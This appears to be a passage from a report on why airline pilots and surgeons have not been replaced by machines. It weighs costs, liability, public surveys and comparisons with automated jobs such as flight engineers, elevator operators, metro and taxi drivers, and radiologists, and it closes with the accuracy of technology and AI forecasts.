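- **Equipment.** Suppose the extra sensors, computers and radio links cost $10 million per aircraft and last 20 years. Without interest, that is about $475 a flight. This is a guess, but it should be similar with one pilot or none, because a single-pilot airliner must be able to land itself if the pilot falls ill.
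- **Fuel.** The trip burns 26,662 pounds. At $2.50 a gallon, UBS's 1 percent saving is worth about $100.
- **Accidents.** Holbrook and colleagues put the fatal accident rate at 2 in 10 million flights. If such an accident killed 150 people and cost $10 million for each, the average cost would be $300 a flight. Airlines and manufacturers already bear this cost, largely through insurance, so only an increase counts against the savings.

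| Dollars per flight | One pilot | No pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot cost saved | 1,475 | 2,950 |
| Fuel saved | 0 | 100 |
| Ground monitoring | −295 | −295 |
| Extra equipment | −475 | −475 |
| Saving if accidents stay as rare as now | 705 | 2,280 |
| Saving if fatal accidents double | 405 | 1,980 |

With 150 passengers aboard, removing both pilots would save about $15 a passenger, while removing one would save less than $5. A single-pilot airliner needs much of the same equipment as a pilotless one but saves only half the pilot cost, so its savings could disappear much more easily. If the extra equipment cost $25 million per aircraft instead of $10 million, removing one pilot would save nothing.

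Ordinary compensation would cancel the savings from pilotless aircraft only if they crashed far more often than today's airliners. The fatal accident rate would have to rise more than eightfold at $10 million a death, or roughly triple at $39 million, the average of the two Chicago awards. Regulators and passengers would presumably reject aircraft that dangerous long before lawsuits made them unprofitable.

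A bigger financial danger is that every aircraft of the same type runs the same software. An airline can keep flying after one captain makes a mistake, but if a software fault causes a crash, regulators may ground the whole fleet, as they did with the MAX. In this example, 500 pilotless airliners would save about $1.2 billion a year, less than the $1.7 billion that airlines received for the MAX grounding. An airline that had let its pilots go could not simply put them back in the cockpit while engineers fixed the software.

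The example leaves out the cost of designing and certifying the aircraft, which could run to billions of dollars. It also uses American pay, which is higher than in most countries. Even so, the savings look large enough to have interested airlines if a safe machine had existed.

### The surgeon's fee

Replacing surgeons would have saved a smaller share of the bill. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays a surgeon very roughly $1,300 for a hip replacement and the hospital about ten times as much. A surgeon with the average pay of $364,360 who did 300 operations a year would earn a similar amount, about $1,200, for each one. A free robot would save around a tenth of the cost of a hip replacement, because the hospital would still need the operating room, the implant, the nurses and the bed.

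A robot that replaced the surgeon would also cost money. A da Vinci surgical robot costs roughly $2 million, or $1,000 an operation if a hospital uses it 250 times a year for eight years. Instruments add about $1,800 per operation. Hospitals therefore often spend more on the robot for an operation than the surgeon earns from it, and they still pay the surgeon. They must have bought robots for reasons other than saving on surgeons' pay, such as attracting patients and surgeons, or because they expected faster recoveries.

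American hospitals also have less reason to replace surgeons than airlines have to replace pilots, because the savings might go to someone else. An airline pays its own pilots, but many surgeons bill the patient's insurer separately. If a robot did their work, the hospital would pay for the robot while the insurer saved the surgeon's fee. A hospital that employs its surgeons would keep more of the savings.

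The strongest financial argument for a robot surgeon is that, besides saving the surgeon's fee, it might work at night, operate in towns that have no surgeon, or cause fewer complications. Avoiding one serious complication can save more than a surgeon's fees for several operations. But these benefits depended on having a robot that could operate safely on its own, which nobody had.

### Whether liability delayed replacement

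The three cases contain no direct evidence that liability delayed the replacement of pilots or surgeons, such as an insurer refusing to cover a pilotless airliner or a company abandoning a working robot surgeon on its lawyers' advice. Companies could have made such decisions privately, so the cases do not rule out that liability caused delays.

Companies' public statements suggest that liability was a minor worry. In 2017 Mike Sinnett, who led product development at Boeing, said he had no idea how regulators would certify a self-flying airliner, and that it would have to land as safely as Sullenberger did on the Hudson. Bouchard and Baggioni named passengers, regulators and pilots as the obstacles. They counted lower insurance and settlement costs among the savings because they expected automation to prevent crashes. These statements all predate the 737 MAX crashes, which may have made manufacturers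 more cautious.

When companies thought a machine that acts on its own worked, they sold it, even though they could expect lawsuits if it failed. Examples include Garmin's emergency landing system, eye lasers and the prostate water jet. Intuitive kept expanding after the Taylor ruling.

Liability may also have affected what companies chose to build. A manufacturer that keeps a surgeon or a pilot in charge can share the blame, as Intuitive did in the Taylor trial. It also avoids having to prove that its machine can make the professional's decisions. Both are reasons to sell a tool instead of a replacement, and the court cases don't show how much each one mattered.

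Insurers would have had as little evidence as regulators. An insurer pricing a policy for a pilotless airliner would have had to charge for the possibility that the aircraft was much more dangerous than its manufacturer believed.

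## Surveys of passengers, patients and professionals

Pilotless airliners would also have needed willing passengers. In surveys from 2003 to 2025, only a minority of people said outright that they would fly on a plane without a pilot, and some executives have named public distrust as the main obstacle. But no airline has ever offered such a flight, so passengers have never had the chance to refuse one. Distrust could therefore have kept pilots in the cockpit only if companies and regulators held back because they expected it.

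### Flying with no pilot

*Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (Stewart and Harris, 2019) cites a survey from 2003, the year of Brain's essay, in which only 10.5 percent of respondents would have flown as passengers on a pilotless aircraft, while about half accepted one for cargo. This was apparently the American poll of 50 men and 50 women described in Aviation Week's *Public ready to accept use of UAVs for carrying cargo, survey says*. With a sample that small, the true share of willing passengers could have been between about 6 and 18 percent.

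In 2017 UBS, the bank that estimated the savings from pilotless aircraft, surveyed about 8,000 people on whether they would fly in a pilotless plane. According to Adams, 54 percent said they would not and 17 percent said they would. Among Americans, 27 percent were willing, compared with 15 percent of people in Britain, France and Germany.

Researchers at Kingston University London surveyed 312 passengers, mostly based in Britain, and got similar results in *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025). Of those surveyed, 23 percent said they would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft, and 61 percent said they were unlikely or very unlikely to.

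Stewart and Harris believed that people were becoming more accepting, because a study published in 2015 had found that 34.8 percent would more likely than not be willing to fly. But UBS found only 17 percent two years later. The researchers asked different people different questions, so their results do not form a trend. The closest comparison is between young people. In 2017, 30 percent of those aged 25 to 34 told UBS they were likely to fly without a pilot. In the Kingston survey, where 93 percent of respondents were 18 to 34, only 23 percent said so. These figures do not suggest that young people became more willing in the eight years between the surveys, though the Kingston researchers recruited partly through social media and did not try to represent all passengers.

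### Flying with one pilot

Answers about flying with a single pilot vary much more. Stewart and Harris surveyed 117 people in Britain through a public online link. For *Measuring willingness to fly onboard aircraft* (2024), Hanaran, Angelo and colleagues paid 254 people to take a survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. The Australian pilots' union AIPA commissioned a poll of 1,022 Australian adults.

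| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart and Harris | Whether they would be willing to fly short-haul with one pilot | 46% willing, 49% not willing, the rest undecided |
| Hanaran and colleagues | To rate their willingness to fly with two pilots, with one, and with one plus AI | Averages of 1.01, 0.97 and 0.96, with no significant difference |
| AIPA | How safe they would feel with one pilot instead of two | 89% less safe, including 65% much less safe; 2% safer |

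The wording of the questions explains much of the difference. AIPA's question led people to compare one pilot with two, and hardly anyone would call one safer. But a passenger can feel less safe and still board, as people do in bad weather. Hanaran and colleagues asked about willingness to fly, which is closer to what an airline needs to know. Their result may be too favorable, though, because paid respondents sometimes rush, and careless answers hide real differences.

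Stewart and Harris also held four focus groups with 18 people. Nine were willing to fly with one pilot, six were not, and three were unsure. People in every group brought up the Germanwings crash, and several worried that a lone pilot might have a heart attack. The FAA and the researchers who studied smaller crews for EASA were concerned about the same dangers.

### What changes people's answers

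Lower fares can make people more willing to fly without a pilot. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who taught at MIT, used to ask students whether they would take a pilotless flight from Boston to Los Angeles. Two or three raised their hands, but more than half did when she offered a $50 fare, according to IEEE Spectrum's *When Will We Have Unmanned Commercial Airliners?*. But Fox Business' *Airlines and passengers to benefit from pilotless planes, says new study* reports that half of the respondents to a UBS survey would not buy a ticket for a pilotless flight even if it was cheaper.

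Removing pilots would not have saved airlines enough to offer a discount as large as Cummings's. UBS thought American fares might fall by 11 percent if airlines passed on all the savings. On the flight from Newark to San Juan, the saving was at most about $15 a passenger. Stewart and Harris asked about fares 20 and 50 percent lower, which the savings would not have covered either.

Their analysis has another weakness. They correctly classified 86 percent of respondents as willing, unwilling or undecided from their attitudes to the pilot's fitness, the technology, and the price and airline. But most of the statements that measured these attitudes included the words "I would be willing to fly", so respondents were partly answering the same question twice.

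In the UBS survey, willingness to fly without a pilot also varied with age. Among people aged 25 to 34, 30 percent were likely to do so and 40 percent were unlikely to, compared with 10 and 60 percent of those aged 55 to 64. If young people keep their opinions, acceptance across the population will grow as they get older. But they may become more cautious with age, and a single survey cannot show which will happen.

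A human supervisor on the ground reassures some people. Earlier studies that Stewart and Harris cite found that passengers were most willing to fly with two pilots, less willing with one pilot and help from the ground, and least willing with no pilot. Members of the focus groups liked the idea that someone could override the computer, though some asked what would happen if the connection failed or a hacker got in. Nearly 80 percent of American adults polled for the North American pilots' union said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe, according to an opinion article by a union representative in Fortune (2024).

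Proof of safety had the largest effect. When the Kingston researchers asked whether people would fly on a pilotless aircraft with a better safety record than aircraft flown by humans, 78 percent said they were likely (47 percent) or highly likely (31 percent) to do so, compared with 23 percent without that assurance. AVweb reported that Matt Vance, a researcher at Saint Louis University, similarly found that 25 years of uneventful pilotless cargo flights would make people more willing to fly without a pilot.

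The change from 23 to 78 percent suggests that most of these young passengers doubted the machine's safety and did not object to machines as such. But the higher figure came from asking them to assume the machine was safe, which engineers have not been able to show. An airline could not reach that figure by advertising without first having the safety record.

### Being operated on by a robot

Surveys about surgery are harder to interpret because many people think today's surgical robots already work alone. *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, a 2026 survey in the United Arab Emirates, found that only a minority of respondents understood how the surgeon controls the robot, although most were highly educated. A third preferred robot-assisted to conventional surgery. About a third thought robot-assisted surgery was safe, and they were much more likely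 to prefer it.

Some survey respondents who reject robotic surgery are therefore rejecting a machine that hospitals do not have. In another survey, respondents became significantly more comfortable with robotic surgery after reading facts about it. Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, avoided the confusion by first defining three kinds of robot: one that takes no action of its own, one that guides the surgeon and needs the surgeon's input, and one that performs tasks without direct human interaction.

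When people compared surgical scenarios, they rated a surgeon operating with a robot highest, but they preferred a robot acting alone to a surgeon operating by hand. They were more open to robot surgeons than passengers were to pilotless aircraft. The robots were hypothetical, however, and respondents probably assumed they would work.

### Pilots, surgeons and medical students

The Kingston researchers also questioned 15 pilots. All but one agreed that automation had made flying safer, but 12 opposed removing pilots altogether, and only one thought a pilotless aircraft could match human decisions in an emergency. About 70 percent saw pilotless aircraft as a long-term threat to pilots' jobs, while 40 percent expected new work, such as supervising flights remotely. The sample was small, and the pilots' expertise can't be separated from their interest in keeping their jobs, so the survey is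 better evidence of their reasons than of how common their opinions are.

Readers of AVweb, an aviation news site, were also more skeptical than other people. In Vance's survey of 1,506 people, 36 percent of the 355 AVweb readers put their chance of agreeing to fly without a crew above 50 percent, compared with 44 percent of all respondents. The share among respondents who were not AVweb readers works out to about 46 percent.

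Pilots who have tried the alternatives may be less hostile to them. Walter Johnson, a NASA psychologist, told Adams that the crews in NASA's single-pilot simulator research were less negative than he had expected. They did not want to fly alone, but thought it would probably work with a copilot on the ground.

Pilots' opinions probably influence passengers. In a nationally representative poll in February 2025, Americans had more confidence in pilots to keep flying safe than in anyone else the pollsters named, according to AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation*.

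Surveys of medical workers mostly concern robots that a surgeon controls, so they provide little evidence of how surgeons would react to being replaced. Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024), in *Robots for surgeons?*, surveyed 197 healthcare workers and potential patients. Respondents were more willing to have robotic surgery if they trusted the robot and if they believed the surgeon could operate it competently.

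Future doctors can be wary too. In *Medical students' perceptions and curriculum preferences for robotic surgery in Oman*, 17.7 percent of about 520 students would refuse robotic surgery altogether and 1.5 percent were fully willing to have it, though two thirds thought robotic surgery was more precise than traditional surgery.

### What people say and what they do

Survey respondents who say no to a pilotless flight or a robotic operation do not lose a cheap ticket or a convenient departure, and they cannot ask a doctor or look up a safety record before answering. Surveys are fairly good at showing which groups are more reluctant and what worries them, but poor at predicting how many people will buy a ticket.

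EHang, a Chinese company whose two-seat aircraft China certified in 2023, is the nearest thing to a pilotless airline. Invited passengers, some of them senior officials, flew for free on the first demonstration flights, according to Flying's *EHang Makes World’s First Commercial Electric Air Taxi Flight*. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that EHang had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei by September 2026.

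A tiny minority of Hefei's around ten million residents could have filled every seat on those flights, so the flights do not show that most people there would board the aircraft. But a new service needs only a minority. If 1,000 people a day fly between two cities and 17 percent of them, the UBS figure, would accept a pilotless plane, those 170 passengers would be enough to fill one flight on a 150-seat aircraft. The actual number would be lower because some of them would be traveling with people who refused. On a route with 300 passengers a day, only about 50 would accept.

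A proper test of whether people do what they tell pollsters would need a survey before a service starts and figures on its use afterwards, in the same place. Such evidence is rare. Virginia Tech's *Perspectives on drone delivery* surveyed 821 people in Christiansburg, Virginia, where Wing had started delivering goods by drone in 2019. The researchers noted that no earlier study had examined opinion in a community that had experienced such a service. Receiving a parcel is a much smaller risk than boarding a plane. Driverless taxis are a closer comparison, and many people ride in them in cities where they operate, although many Americans tell pollsters they would be afraid to.

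Surgical patients have accepted machines that survey respondents say they would avoid. Millions of patients or their families have agreed to da Vinci operations. Many people also choose laser eye surgery, and most of them pay for it themselves. Unlike survey respondents, these patients had a doctor who recommended the machine and stayed in the room.

### Whether distrust kept pilots in the cockpit

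Boeing executives have repeatedly described public attitudes as an obstacle to flying with fewer or no pilots. John Tracy, then the company's chief technology officer, said around 2016 that Boeing could solve the problem of autonomous flight, and that the remaining questions were certification, regulation and "even more significantly, public perception". According to Adams, Charles Toups, a vice president in Boeing's research division, thought persuading passengers to take a single-pilot jet might take a "couple of decades". In 2022 Alexander Feldman, Boeing's president for Southeast Asia, said the psychological barriers were probably harder than the technological ones (quoted in Whitley, 2022, *Airlines want you to get comfortable with flying without a co-pilot*).

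These statements show that Boeing expected passengers to be distrustful. They are weaker evidence that distrust stopped the company, because a manufacturer would rather blame nervous passengers than its own technology. Feldman also said the technology for single-pilot flight already existed, but the later study for EASA did not support that claim.

Public distrust may also have influenced Congress. A 2018 bill included a provision that would have had the FAA report on research into cargo aircraft flown by one pilot with help from the ground or a computer. The pilots' union ALPA published a poll in which 81 percent of Americans said they would not be comfortable on an airplane without pilots. Transportation Today reported that the union published it to influence the debate and counter people interested in automated aircraft. Congress left the provision out of the final law. It is hard to tell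 how much public opinion contributed, because the poll was about planes with no pilots rather than cargo planes with one, and the union was also lobbying against the provision.

Regulators acted as if they could deal with public distrust later. Whitley reports that more than 40 countries asked ICAO in 2022 to help make single-pilot flights possible, although surveys had been finding passengers reluctant for years. The countries' condition was that the flights be at least as safe as those with two pilots. When EASA set the idea aside in 2025, it cited safety, and the pilots' federation IFALPA quoted that finding in its own paper to ICAO. In China, EHang already had a certificate that allowed it to sell tickets, but it had not started commercial service by September 2026. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* attributes this to a regulatory stall, not to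 a lack of passengers.

Cargo airlines offer the best test of whether passengers' distrust kept pilots in the cockpit. They carry no passengers, and about half the public already accepted pilotless cargo aircraft in 2003. If distrust had been the main obstacle, cargo airlines should have dropped their pilots first, as Brain expected FedEx to do, but large freighters still had two pilots at the end of 2026.

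Passengers' distrust could still have affected freighters indirectly. Many freighters are versions of passenger jets, so a manufacturer that expected passengers to refuse a pilotless airliner had less reason to develop the technology for either. US law also required two pilots on large cargo aircraft. But IEEE Spectrum, which called the public's attitude by far the biggest impediment, also described other problems that would have held back a pilotless freighter too: aircraft that could not reliably spot other planes, radio links with too little capacity, and an industry that saw no great profit in the idea.

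## Comparison with other jobs that were or were not automated

Several obstacles kept pilots at little risk of replacement, so their case alone cannot show which mattered most. Other jobs help separate these obstacles, because machines took over some of those jobs despite unions, regulators and nervous customers.

### The flight engineer

The flight engineer's job existed partly because of regulation. In 1948 US regulators began requiring an engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds, although most manufacturers and the airlines' trade association objected. The DC-6 had entered service a year earlier with a two-person cockpit. The FAA dropped the weight limit in 1965, then certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

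Airlines could then legally fly these jets with two people, but unions could still bargain for three. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the dispute airline by airline. In 1970 arbitrators put a third crew member on United's 737s for the length of a union contract, and three other airlines accepted the same arrangement. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly with two because it flew in light traffic and good weather. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its crews to two, and the dispute lasted until 1979. United flew the 737 with three people until 1981, 13 years after it received its first one, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

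The dispute peaked over the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9 that the FAA certified for two pilots in 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that the government named the task force after a deal with the pilots' union averted a walkout. Its three members had 120 days. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights and visited manufacturers in the United States and Europe.

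Accident statistics alone could not settle whether jets were safer with two crew members or three. Boeing left out accidents that it considered unrelated to the crew and concluded that two-person jets were safer. A critic at Western Airlines used the official accident causes instead and got the opposite result. A 1969 study by United and the union found that the third person spotted significantly more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot did. Pilots' opinions mostly depended on what they were used to flying.

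The task force decided unanimously that two pilots were enough for the DC-9-80, and that the planned Boeing 757 and 767 could be safe with two. McLucas, the chairman, had once run the FAA, whose decision he was reviewing. But the task force also had evidence that nobody has for one-pilot airliners, because jets with two-person crews had carried passengers since the mid-1960s. In 1980 they made 42 percent of scheduled departures, and American airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights. By the rule of three, the two-person share of those flights shows only that the fatal accident rate with two-person crews was below about one in 560,000, but the task force could also compare records from many earlier years.

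The pilots' union ALPA now says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that it accepted two-person crews only after rigorous testing. Unions delayed the change on some aircraft by more than a decade but did not prevent it. The two remaining pilots took over the flight engineer's tasks that the new equipment could not do, so the machines never had to do the whole job.

### Elevator operators

Elevators that passengers could operate themselves were on sale long before most building owners bought one. Fox News dates the invention to 1900 and IEEE Spectrum dates Otis's first installation to 1924, but both report that the public got used to these elevators only around the 1950s.

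Once the change began, elevator operators' jobs disappeared quickly. New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The number fell by about 9 percent a year. The union president expected the job to be gone from the city within a decade. At the same pace, nearly 4,000 operators would still have had jobs in 1973, so the forecast was a little early but right about the direction.

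Some passengers were afraid of elevators without operators at first. Some young women refused to enter an empty one and waited for one with about half a dozen people in it. They apparently worried less about the machinery than about being alone with a stranger. Operators had provided some security, which building owners gave up when they eliminated the job.

Elevators were easier to automate than airliners because an elevator can stop when something goes wrong. Brakes hold the car, and the passengers wait for someone to get them out. Being stuck is rarely dangerous, so the elevator does not need to solve the problem itself.

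Automation has rarely eliminated a whole occupation. The economist James Bessen compared the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with those in later censuses and found that automation had eliminated only one, elevator operator, Quartz reported. Another 32 disappeared because demand fell, and five, including telegraph operator, because their technology became obsolete. This is a useful reference class for forecasts that a whole profession will vanish, but an occupation that lost nine tenths of its workers would still count as a survivor. A job inside a broader category, as flight engineers are in today's pilot statistics, could also vanish without being counted.

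### Drivers on automatic metro lines

A metro line needs no driver if its trains can start, stop, open their doors and deal with faults by themselves. According to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), by the international public transport association UITP, the first such lines opened in 1981. Thirteen cities had one in 2000, and 60 did at the end of 2023. By then these lines totaled 2,279 kilometers, only 11 percent of the world's metro length.

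Engineers can simplify a metro train's surroundings far more than an aircraft's. Trains run on their own track, glass doors can keep people off it, and a train in trouble can usually stop and wait. Staff in a control room watch the line.

*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, which used questionnaires and interviews covering 23 lines, suggests that running trains without staff aboard can cut staff numbers by 30 to 70 percent. Wage costs fall by less if the remaining staff earn more. Only two metros estimated the return on the investment, which they put at 10 to 15 percent a year. Community of Metros, a group of operators that compare their performance, found that some lines able to run without staff aboard give up part of the saving by still putting an attendant on every train.

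The return is much worse on an old line, because the operator has to pay for new trains, signals and platform doors while passengers keep using it. Paris began converting Line 4 in 2016. Driverless and driven trains shared the track from September 2022, and the last drivers left in December 2023. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* reports that the line delivered 91 percent of its planned peak service before the conversion and 102 percent afterwards. RATP Dev sells metro operation to cities, so it has reason to choose a successful example. It also advises operators to show drivers, before the work starts, what other jobs they can move to, such as supervising or driving on another line.

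London decided against driverless trains. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* describes a leaked estimate that converting the whole network would cost more than £7 billion and leave the city £5.6 billion worse off after savings and extra revenue. According to the same document, driverless trains would be reasonable value if they came with an upgrade that a line needed anyway. The Independent reported in 2024 that London's mayor had ended the work because it would cost billions of pounds a line. The technology had worked elsewhere for four decades by then, so London kept its drivers because of cost rather than technical limits.

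### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that "it might be 10 years". People who retell the remark often leave out the 10-year estimate, but both periods had passed by the end of 2026.

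Gans, an economist who was there when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was about what the software would be able to do. The advice also assumed that a radiologist's job consists of reading images, that hospitals would adopt the software quickly and that the number of scans would not grow much. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed the advice, there would have been almost no new ones from about 2021.

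Instead, hospitals wanted more radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55 percent after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The Mayo Clinic is rich and not typical, but national figures also suggest strong demand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5 percent more radiology jobs between 2024 and 2034, against 3 percent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts radiologists' average pay at $571,000 in 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes 600 unfilled jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, but it is less relevant than its title suggests because those jobs are for the technologists who run the scanners.

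Hinton was much closer on the technology. AI can now detect abnormalities, measure tumors, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation (Wu, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, 2026). In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading work (Hernström et al., 2025). Two radiologists normally read each scan there, but in the trial only one read the scans that the software rated low-risk. This resembles the flight engineer's case, in which a machine replaced one member of a team and left another to check it.

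The number of radiologists did not fall when each scan took less work, because doctors ordered more scans for an aging population. Radiologists also choose the type of scan, compare the scan with the patient's history, discuss it with other doctors, and sign the report. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton later admitted he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change. He still thought he was right about the direction, and expected AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

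The advice may have done some harm. A young doctor wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions, and that some centers had backlogs of months. These few cases are not enough to determine how much the forecast contributed to the shortage.

### Taxi drivers

Companies set dates for driverless taxis and missed them. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft expected most of its rides to be driverless within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. The forecasters were selling cars or rides and raising money, so they had reasons to name early dates.

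But driverless taxis did arrive. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened them to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and reported more than 400,000 rides a week in American cities in February 2026. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo was doing the work of about 5,000 drivers. More than a million Americans drive for ride-hailing apps, many of them part time, so the effect on jobs across the country was still small. It will be larger in the few cities with many of the cars. London had no driverless passenger services in late 2025, according to TaxiPoint, and was waiting for national rules.

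A driverless car that can't handle a situation can often pull over and get instructions from a person in a remote office. A company can also start in one sunny city with wide roads, map it in detail and keep its cars off the roads in bad weather. Waymo did much of this.

Cars also produce safety evidence much faster than airliners do. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.25 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was safer, and a few thousand busy taxis can drive that far in about two years. Crashes with serious injuries are more common, so a company can compare those sooner. Waymo's own comparison, covering more than 100 million miles by September 2025, found roughly 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

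Regulators could still stop a fleet after one accident. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later. The ability to pull over makes cars easier to automate, but in this case pulling over caused much of the harm because the car's software did not identify the person underneath.

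### The cases side by side

The table compares these jobs with those of pilots and surgeons. The last column lists who could help if a machine failed after the worker had gone. Many entries are judgments, and another author might fill some in differently.

| Job | Machine able to do the whole job | Cost of a rare failure | Who certifies | Who is liable | Saving per worker | Person still within reach |
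|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer: gone from new jets | Yes, with pilots doing what was left | Up to a whole aircraft | FAA, with a workload test | Airline and manufacturer | One of three cockpit salaries | Two pilots in the same cockpit |
| Elevator operator: almost gone | Yes | Usually a stuck elevator | City or state inspectors | Building owner and manufacturer | A low wage, but for every elevator and shift | Building staff, by alarm or phone |
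| Metro driver: gone from about a tenth of track | Yes, on a closed line | Usually a stopped train, at worst many deaths | Rail safety authority | Operator and manufacturer | One wage per train, minus the cost of conversion | Control room and staff on the line |
| Taxi driver: going in some cities | Yes, in areas the company has mapped | Usually one or a few people | In the US, mostly states | Fleet company | The largest cost of a ride | Remote staff, and the car can stop |
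| Radiologist: still there | No, though AI reads many scans | One patient, or many if the same error repeats | FDA for software, states for doctors | Radiologist, hospital and software maker | About $571,000 a year | The treating doctor, who may not notice |
| Airline pilot: still there | No | A whole aircraft | FAA, under international rules | Airline and manufacturer | About $232,000 a year | Ground staff, if the radio link works |
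| Surgeon: still there | No | One patient | FDA for robots, states for doctors | Surgeon, hospital and manufacturer | About $364,000 a year | Nurses who could not finish the operation |

In every job that was eliminated, machines could do all the work that the remaining staff did not take over. That was not true of radiologists, pilots or surgeons. Failures were also easy to deal with in the eliminated jobs, because a pilot was still in the cockpit or the vehicle could stop and wait for help. They are harder to deal with on an airliner over the Atlantic, which cannot stop, or during surgery, when a patient with an open abdomen cannot wait long.

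High pay did not make replacement more likely. The three best-paid groups in the table kept their jobs, while elevator operators, who earned little, lost theirs. Total savings and the price of the machine mattered more, as the Paris and London metros show. Every job in the table, including those that disappeared, had someone who certified the equipment and someone who could be sued. Unions fought for flight engineers, and passengers were nervous about automatic elevators, but machines eventually took over both jobs.

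The comparison suggests an order of importance for the obstacles to replacing pilots and surgeons:

1. **The machine could not do the whole job.** If Congress had dropped the two-pilot rule in 2003 and every passenger had been willing, airlines would still have had no pilotless airliner to buy. Hospitals had no robot surgeon to buy either.
2. **Nobody could take over safely or prove that nobody needed to.** This mattered most for pilots, since proof would take tens of millions of flights.
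3. **The savings were uncertain.** They were modest for one-pilot airliners and small for surgery, though probably large enough for a pilotless airliner that worked.
4. **Rules would have caused delay.** They stopped airlines from collecting evidence on smaller crews, and would have held up a finished machine for years.
5. **Liability and public distrust came last.** They may have discouraged companies from trying, but people accepted elevators, driverless trains and robotaxis once these were working, and companies accepted the lawsuits.

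The first two are hard to separate because handling rare emergencies is part of a pilot's job. A machine that couldn't handle them would fail on both counts.

Seven cases cannot establish this order statistically. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example. The features also tend to occur together, since jobs in which mistakes kill people usually have strict licensing, high pay and a cautious public. The table includes these cases because they are famous or because forecasters argued about them, and anyone filling it in already knows how each has turned out so far. Telephone operators, bank tellers or toll collectors might suggest a different pattern. Radiologists and taxi drivers may also change columns, because their outcomes are not yet settled.

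### How accurate technology forecasts are

The Japanese surveys provide the longest record of expert forecasts that were later checked. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how expert panels reviewed the topics from the five surveys between 1971 and 1992. About 70 percent had come true at least in part by the end of 2009. Topics in health, life science and the environment came true more often than those in transport and energy, and topics expected soon came true more often than distant ones.

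The 70 percent figure is generous because the panels counted partial successes. In 1992 the experts expected AI that imitated the brain's thought process by 2017, and in 2009 the panel marked this as partially realized, although AI could then do little that resembled thinking. The review also didn't assess whether things happened on time, which matters most here. Yokoo explains that it was often hard to say in which year something had come true.

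The reasons the forecasts failed fit the comparison of jobs fairly well. Technical problems were the most common reason overall, and the panels cited them for more than three quarters of the failed medical topics. Cost was a major reason in transport, as it was for the London Underground. In some fields another technology arrived first. The experts had expected digital telephone lines to connect nearly every country by 2004, but the internet overtook them.

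Accuracy also varied by field in Richard Albright's (2002) review of a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half of the forecasts came true, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications did. Brain was similarly right about processing power but wrong that machines would replace pilots.

Forecasts about AI itself have a mixed history. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. More than a third of them, regardless of when they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away, and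 experts' dates were much like non-experts'. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala could show that the predictions followed a suspicious pattern but not how often they were wrong.

### Forecasts that were too slow

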